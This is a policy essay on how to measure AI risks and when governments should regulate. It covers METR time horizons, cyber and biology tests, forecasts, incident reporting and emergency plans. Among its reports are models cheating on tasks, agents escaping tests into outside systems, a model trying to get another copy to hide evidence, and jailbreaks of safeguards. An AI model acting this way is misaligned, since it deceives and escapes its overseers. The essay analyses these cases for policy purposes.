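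| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, which is a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Neither extreme is clearly right, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. METR considered none of the three values robust. It relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That is sensible for a single model, but nobody can then use the model as new evidence for the trend, because the judgment already relied on it.

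METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any one model's horizon. METR treats the time people need for each task as known exactly, although it often comes from only a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If a government planned to act when models reached a particular horizon, an error of that size would make it act about five months too early or too late.

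Changing the tasks can also affect the estimated pace. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for the newer GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, which raises annual growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. One reason for such jumps is that few tasks are long enough to test the best models. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 in the range that mattered when the paper was published, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

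A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The larger doubt is whether success on such tasks carries over to ordinary work. Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also tested models on tasks that require judgment. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains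 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that, between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks in the company's own research that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Completing just under half of such tasks implies a horizon of perhaps three hours in real work, well below the 11 hours that METR's strictest count gave a model from June. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that forecasters who extend METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He has a good case about current ability, but the success rate in OpenAI's figures also doubled in seven months, which gives little reason to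 expect progress to stop.

Asking users is no substitute for such measurements. Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR put the company's overall progress at only about twice its earlier pace. People may exaggerate how much a tool helps them, and a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for computing power.

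A trend can therefore support a conditional warning about AI's abilities, but not a probability of harm.

### What independent testers can add

The UK AI Security Institute tests some dangerous abilities directly. *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a mock company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. With the same amount of computing, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. Giving the models ten times as much computing improved their results by up to 59 per cent, so testers who use too little computing can seriously underestimate a model's abilities.

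A success in such a test proves that a model can do the task, but a model that fails might still succeed on another attempt, or with different tools or a larger budget. Nobody was defending the mock network, so a model that succeeded there may still fail against a network with active defenders.

The institute also tests safeguards by trying to make models answer dangerous questions that they should refuse. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it said that its experts had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, but that the time they needed rose from about ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. This helps officials decide whether safeguards are worth requiring. However, the finding applies only to those two models, and a criminal could switch to one with weaker safeguards.

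When two groups test the same thing separately and get similar results, those results are somewhat more credible. Using only mathematics tasks, the British institute estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at 30 minutes. This is within the range of 15 to 40 minutes that the other researchers found using different tasks.

### A trial with laboratory novices

Testing an AI model alone cannot show whether it would help an untrained person make a biological weapon, because the person has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt safe laboratory tasks resembling those needed to produce a virus. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other half only the internet.

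About 5 per cent of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the group without it. But the group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it is weak evidence against a smaller effect. If AI had doubled the share who completed the core tasks, from 6.6 to about 13 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only about a 28 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A doubling would matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying. The trial also does not show how much AI can help someone who already has laboratory training, and developers had released better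 models by the time it was published.

An advisory body could still ask for more such trials. They measure what people do with AI, which no benchmark does, and a government could have one ready to run whenever a much better model appears.

### Near misses

In 2026, AI agents accessed real computer systems without permission several times, including in the break-in at Hugging Face during a test. None of these incidents became a catastrophe, but an AI panel can treat them as valuable evidence, as airlines do with near collisions, which are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

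The incidents show that agents can get out of a test environment and into somebody else's computers, which until then was mostly a prediction. Outsiders cannot work out how often this happens, because they don't know how many comparable tests companies have run or how many break-ins went unnoticed. Ten known break-ins would be a rate of 1 in 100 if companies had run 1,000 such tests, and 1 in 10,000 if they had run 100,000.

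More reports may also mean better monitoring. OpenAI told METR about Sol's misconduct inside the company, which included trying to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR was somewhat reassured, because this showed that OpenAI could catch such behaviour. It added that it might worry more if later models seemed to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR's reasoning is sound, but it is hard for an adviser to interpret the number of incidents if both many and few can count as bad news. To tell whether a change in that number comes from the models' behaviour or from the monitoring, investigators could plant misconduct in the records and see how much of it the monitors find.

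A near miss is most informative when investigators record what stopped it, because they can then tell whether the defences worked or the company was lucky. An agent might break through three barriers before the fourth holds as its designers intended, or it might be stopped only because an engineer happened to notice a strange file. The UN panel points to public incident databases at the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and to an upcoming EU requirement to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems. Each entry would be more useful if it stated which barriers failed and which one held.

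### What forecasters say

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to human survival, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent several months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Their discussions barely reduced the difference.

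The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After eight weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Breaking the question into steps does not guarantee agreement either. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities and arrived at about 5 per cent by 2070. Reviewers of his argument estimated the same six probabilities, and their results ranged from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent.

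Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Several systems did so in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. But when the institute compared people's accuracy on the early questions with their views on extinction, it found no relationship, so the results did not show whose forecasts of extinction to trust.

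Forecasts of when AI will transform research differ nearly as much. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. After METR's report on Anthropic, the blogger thezvi judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress was several months ahead of that scenario. Naam looked at OpenAI's figures for the same autumn and found that progress was falling further behind it. Both could be right about their own measure, because thezvi was looking at how quickly Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising, while Naam was looking at which real tasks OpenAI's agents could finish with 80 per cent reliability.

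Cotra calculated that naively extrapolating the acceleration METR found would give superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, within a year. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow once companies could no longer increase one kind of training so quickly, but its median forecast still put AI with general human ability only three years away.

A panel should not count such forecasts as independent evidence, because many of them rest on the same METR chart and will be wrong together if it is misleading. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

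### The case against using these probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both helped with the 2026 International AI Safety Report, argue that governments should not act on estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI. They consider three ways of justifying a probability. The first is to count similar past cases, as insurers do, but there are none for extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a tested theory, as astronomers do, but nobody has such a theory for AI and society. The third is personal judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can demonstrate good judgment about events so rare that the Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy, barely separates good forecasts from bad ones.

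They also object on political grounds. A democracy that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and an expert's intuition is not such a reason. The objection is more serious when the possible loss is so large. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 deaths on average, which could justify very expensive rules, yet no forecaster has shown that she can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-thousand chance.

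Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, had defended probabilities of this kind earlier that year in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. People who refuse to give a number still have to describe the risk somehow, and a word like "unlikely" hides how likely they think it is. Some forecasters have also proved well calibrated on many one-off questions that had no obvious base rate. The loggers at Mount St Helens would probably have agreed with him, since they preferred the geologists' rough figures to their own. But those geologists had studied many eruptions, and there has been no extinction by AI to study.

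Another reply is that people also forecast events other than extinction, and some of those forecasts can soon be checked, such as whether an agent will break out of a test in the next six months or whether a model will complete all 32 steps of the mock attack. A panel can score these forecasts and learn whose judgment to trust on similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting as such, so the two sides are closer on this point than the titles of their papers suggest.

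Their objection is convincing against a single probability of extinction, where the estimates of the institute's own panels differed by a factor of more than 150 and early accuracy did not help to choose between them. It is much weaker against forecasts that can be checked within a year or two. An advisory body could publish the spread of its members' views on questions such as extinction risk and put most of its effort into short-term forecasts.

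### An event tree for one AI risk

An event tree can show which of those nearer questions are worth asking. The example below is the risk that an AI agent escapes from a company's test next year and does more than $10 billion of damage. Its conditional probabilities are all invented.

| Step | Central estimate | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent gets into an outside system without permission | 0.9 | 0.8–1 | Several cases in 2026 |
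| It reaches a system that many people depend on, such as a payments network | 0.1 | 0.03–0.3 | Tests on mock networks with no defenders |
| Staff fail to stop it before it does serious damage | 0.05 | 0.005–0.5 | A few near misses |
| The damage exceeds $10 billion | 0.1 | 0.01–0.5 | Ordinary cyberattacks, of which NotPetya in 2017 cost about that much |

The central estimates multiply to 0.00045, or about 1 in 2,200. The result is about 1 in 830,000 if every step is at the bottom of its range, and 7.5 per cent if every step is at the top.

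The first step has the best evidence but affects the result least. Moving it from one end of its range to the other changes the result by a quarter. The same change to the third step, whether staff can stop the agent, multiplies the result by 100. The incidents of 2026 may have convinced many people that the danger is real, but in this tree they settle only the first step, which was nearly settled already.

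The probabilities of several steps could all be near the top of their ranges, because a more capable agent would probably be better at every stage, from finding its way into the payments network to avoiding the staff. If the last three steps were each three times as likely, the overall chance would rise 27-fold, to about 1.2 per cent. An analyst who varies one step at a time would miss this combined effect.

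The tree can also be used to decide what to measure next. Companies could run surprise drills in which an agent tries to escape into a mock network and the staff on duty have to stop it. If the staff stopped it in all of 60 drills, the upper bound on their failure rate would be about 5 per cent instead of 50, and the worst case for the whole tree would fall from 7.5 per cent to 0.75. The drills would be convincing only if neither the staff nor the agent could tell them from a real escape. Companies would also have to repeat them with each new model, since 60 successes against one agent are weak evidence about a more capable one.

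## Should governments act on AI risks before the evidence is in?

A government can regulate AI too early or too late. Bengio and colleagues include both errors in their account of the evidence dilemma. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions only the second, warning that by the time policymakers have the evidence they need, it may be too late to use it. The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and suggests remedies such as harder tests and monitoring of AI systems after release.

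António Guterres told governments "do not wait" at the launch of the panel's report in July 2026 (UN News, 2026). Unlike the panel, he can recommend policy, and he wanted shared rules. Researchers disagree about which rules a government can justify this early.

### Why demanding proof can favour inaction

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that policy needs evidence but argue that a high standard of proof favours inaction, because the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure, such as whether a model insults people, rather than harder questions, such as how it changes a society.

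A new technology can also have a clean record and still be dangerous. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine safe flights before it broke up in 1986. That record is compatible with a 28 per cent chance of disaster on each flight, and the whole fleet's 24 safe flights are compatible with a 12 per cent chance.

Industries have used the demand for proof to delay regulation. Casper and his co-authors ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by Representative Zoe Lofgren and others opposing a Californian AI bill. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but this proves little, because the evidence against smoking was already strong by 1965, which cannot be said of the evidence for an AI catastrophe. It would also have been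 right to ask for more evidence before restricting supersonic airliners in the 1970s.

Casper and his co-authors make a stronger argument about what kind of rule to pass. A substantive rule limits what developers may do, for example by banning the release of certain models. A process rule governs how they work, for example by making them register large models or report incidents. Casper and his co-authors accept that poor evidence can be a reason to put off a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to require reports now, because reports give governments better evidence. They list 15 process rules, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared, only the EU had enacted a duty to report AI incidents as of February 2025.

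### What counts as evidence, and who decides when there is enough

Casper and his co-authors were partly replying to a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 others wrote that highly committal policies should be based on risks that meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper's group found the article's proposals too vague to act on and pointed out that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Such ties are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong.

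The two groups are closer than this suggests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts forecasts, simulations, historical comparisons and attempts to make a model misbehave as evidence, alongside harm that has already happened. Under its "trust but verify" approach, companies would publish information about their models, outsiders would check it, and developers or users would report harm after release. The report also warns that early decisions are hard to reverse, as the history of the internet shows, so if a state waits, others may make the important choices first.

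Somebody still has to judge when the evidence is sufficient. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) found many people producing evidence and a few summarising it, but no established body working out what scientists agree on. He was writing before the UN set up its panel. He wanted NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to take on this task using methods borrowed from the IPCC, though he acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on money from AI companies. A government that waited for consensus would also let any determined dissenter block action. It would do better to ask how many experts put the danger above its own threshold for action.

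### What early rules can cost

California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and to be able to shut those models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, argued that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds to what people can already do with ordinary computers.

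Delaying useful AI tools also harms people, though those people are harder to identify. The UN panel reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and that thousands of them avoided blindness because clinics were ready to treat them. If a badly written rule had delayed that tool for a year, some patients would have gone blind.

Early rules can also write a mistake into law. SB 1047 identified dangerous models partly by the amount of computing power used to train them. Bengio and colleagues report that more of the improvement in models has since come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power as it answers. A law based only on the computing power used in training would therefore have become less accurate at identifying dangerous models within about a year.

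Bommasani and colleagues consider such thresholds imperfect but necessary, and want officials to be able to change what is measured as well as the cutoff. Casper and his co-authors argue that the harm done by a poor threshold depends on what it triggers. A company wrongly made to register a model has to fill in some forms, whereas a mistaken ban affects everyone who would have used the model. I find this persuasive for large companies, though repeated paperwork could be a burden for a firm with ten employees.

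### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will probably change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. This would give societies time to notice harm and respond. They favour policies that help people and institutions withstand and recover from harm, which they call resilience, over rules that restrict who may build or release powerful models.

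They think such restrictions would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge spreads and the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls. Restrictions could also leave everyone dependent on a few companies, so that one flaw would affect millions of users. It may be better to defend the places where an attack would do damage. A government worried about AI-designed viruses could require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, which would also stop criminals who don't use AI.

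British officials have tried something similar in cybersecurity. Two pilot schemes used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. These repairs help whether the next attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent that has escaped from a test.

Resilience offers less protection against irreversible harm. A society can learn from its first large AI-assisted fraud and be better prepared for the second, but it might not recover from the first engineered pandemic. Slow adoption is also less reassuring after the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were still in a company's own test and reached someone else's computers without any customer adopting them.

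### Rules that all of them support

Casper and his co-authors, the California group, and Narayanan and Kapoor would all make developers more open about their most important systems, require reports of harmful incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Governments can adopt these rules without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.

An invented example shows why better information can be worth paying for. Suppose a restriction would cost 100 and prevent a harm of 1,000. Half the experts put the chance of the harm at 2 per cent and the other half at 30, and the government trusts them equally. Restricting AI now costs 100, and doing nothing costs 160 on average. If a reporting rule that costs 5 would show in time which experts are right, the government could restrict AI only if the danger were high. Its average cost would be

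5 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 65.

But if the reports came too late to help, the government would have paid for them and still faced the harm, at an average cost of 165. So requiring reports and waiting is better than restricting AI at once only if the reports have a more than 65 per cent chance of settling the question in time.

A reporting rule also has to give companies a reason to look for problems. Lawyers often advise companies not to document dangers, because an opponent could use the document in court. Casper and his co-authors, who point this out, would require the documents and let courts compare one company's precautions with another's. That may improve precautions, but it may also make staff less candid about mistakes. American aviation largely avoids this problem because NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects confidential reports, and the regulator generally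 may not use a report to punish the person who sent it. AI probably needs both public reporting duties for serious incidents and some legal protection for people who promptly report near misses.

### Commitments that take effect later

A government that is not ready to restrict AI today can decide in advance what would make it do so. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment. (Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic and later joined the company.) Under such a commitment, if a model has a specified capability, its developer must have specified safeguards in place and must delay the model until they are ready. In one of his examples, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that users could not easily get that help.

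Someone who thinks such a model is 20 years away can accept this commitment as readily as someone who expects one next spring, because it requires little action until the model exists. Engineers can also use it to see which safeguards to start building. Karnofsky hoped companies would try voluntary commitments and governments could later turn the ones that worked into law.

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks of roughly this kind in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Several also released models that year with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This standard prompts action sooner than requiring proof would, but it produces more false alarms. The trial with laboratory novices later found no clear benefit from models of that period, though it was too small to exclude a modest one. Companies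 could tolerate a false alarm because refusing some questions about viruses is a much smaller loss to them than withholding a model.

The promises that demanded more of companies proved less durable. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Governments cannot rely much on a pledge that a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome.

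OpenAI's first "Critical" designation shows that a threshold can have some effect. Its 2025 framework reserved that level in cybersecurity for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the level, and it paused any work on the model that was not under stricter controls. It confirmed the designation on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing Astra but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

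So the threshold led to a pause and restrictions, which is more than sceptics of voluntary promises might have expected. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, chose the safeguards and decided they were good enough, all within four weeks of its first warning.

### Who checks the trigger, and what if a rival carries on?

The UN panel points out that developers still define their own risk thresholds, without standard tests or outside verification. This gives them a reason to interpret borderline results favourably. Outside checks are most valuable for such results, as with Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research.

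A government institute could do the checking, but the British and American institutes need a company's permission to test an unreleased model. A private auditor may depend on the company for its next contract. I think a public body should have a legal right to choose the tester, see the unredacted results and publish its conclusion. A model can still behave differently when it detects a test, so an inspector should also see records of how the company uses the model internally.

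Britain currently relies on persuasion. Its AI minister told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Tech.eu, *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety*, 2026). The minister has made this conditional commitment on the companies' behalf, with no agreed measure of adequate control and no penalty for breaking it.

A company that stops may also fall behind a less careful one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a careful company has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it continues, and its rival has a 3 per cent chance. The total risk is just under 4 per cent if both continue and 3 per cent if the careful company stops. The careful company can justify continuing on safety grounds only if its presence reduces its rival's risk from 3 per cent to below about 2, perhaps because the rival copies its safeguards. That could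 happen, but the company has a strong financial interest in believing that it will.

OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company has such a clause, the least careful one can set the standard for all. A law can prevent this within one country, but between countries, each government would need a way to check that the other's companies had also stopped.

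### What governments had prepared by December 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must now report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice, which most leading developers signed, allows two days for a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

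A year after his veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Starting in January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours.

These laws mostly cover harm that has already happened. In California, a loss of control must be reported only if it kills or injures someone, although a separate clause covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Developers might therefore not have to report an agent that escapes and enters an outside system but does no lasting damage, even though such near misses are among the best evidence available.

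American federal agencies have defined near misses but do not require anyone to report them. On 16 October 2026 the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls them the first government effort of this kind. The three agencies advise companies to assume that AI agents will often find and exploit gaps in the companies' controls, to build ways to stop the agents quickly, to hold drills and to use independent auditors.

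The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so they don't count as a control incident. This distinction helps investigators find the cause, but a reporting law that copied the definition would miss some break-ins that do just as much damage.

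In 2024, CISA held two exercises with AI companies and used the exercises to write a guide to sharing information about attacks on AI systems. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI among the risks officials should prepare for.

In Britain, Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the government would set up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. He said the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks. Ministers are considering whether a cybersecurity bill now before Parliament should cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told ITPro that the announcement gave the government no new regulatory power, set no timetable and placed no duty on developers. She said any reporting duty might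 apply only to the victims of incidents, such as hospitals and utilities, and not to AI companies.

British ministers have general emergency powers. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing law is not enough to deal with it. The regulations lapse after 30 days, and Parliament can cancel them sooner. The government did not use these powers even for Covid-19. They would have little effect on a model running in a data centre in Virginia, though ministers could order British hospitals or power companies to disconnect from it.

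No government appears to have published a plan that says which observation would trigger which of its powers over AI.

### Would a sign appear in time?

The argument for preparing now and acting later depends on getting a warning in time. Some AI dangers would probably give one. AI agents that can disrupt a payments network will probably first break into less important systems, and people may notice. Other dangers might give no warning, for example a model that behaves well until it has the means to resist correction, or a criminal who uses AI to make a virus and tells nobody. For those dangers, a response plan is a poor substitute for safeguards that are already in place. A warning also comes too late if it arrives one week ahead and officials need three weeks to assemble a team and find the legal power to act.

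### A plan for a serious AI incident

In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: a model escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, or a released model's safeguards fail and it helps someone make a biological weapon. They recommended borrowing from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare without knowing exactly what will happen or when.

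A plan for the first of those emergencies might include the following steps, which are invented.

| Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment | The developer preserves the records and tells the government within 24 hours | Nobody, since it is automatic |
| An agent enters an outside system, and the developer cannot show within 12 hours that it has stopped | A government team joins the investigation, and the developer suspends similar tests | The head of the response team |
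| An agent disrupts an essential service | Operators switch to manual control, and data centres disconnect the agent | A minister, or a deputy after 15 minutes |

The government would also need to reserve money for the team and decide when suspended tests could resume, for example after an outside investigator had confirmed how the agent escaped. The least disruptive action has the lowest trigger, so a company loses a few hours of work if an alarm at that level is false.

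One objection is that officials will plan for the wrong emergency, as Britain did when it prepared for influenza. Planners can reduce that risk by focusing on preparations that would help in many emergencies, such as knowing whom to call at each company and being able to run a hospital without its usual software. They should test these preparations in exercises with different scenarios.

Disconnecting a data centre could also cause the harm it was meant to prevent, because hospitals and banks may depend on the same machines. The plan should therefore begin with the narrowest step that could work, such as cancelling one AI agent's passwords. Companies would have to show in drills that they can do this quickly.

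Critics of emergency powers may worry more about a minister misusing them than about an AI agent. A government that can order computers offline could use an AI incident as an excuse to silence its opponents. To guard against this, the law could require a judge to review any such order within days and could make the order expire unless Parliament renews it.

A published plan might also help an attacker, or an AI agent that can read it. Officials can keep the technical details secret and still publish what would trigger the plan, what powers the government could use and which offices are responsible. Developers need this information in advance, and voters need it to judge afterwards whether the government did what it promised.
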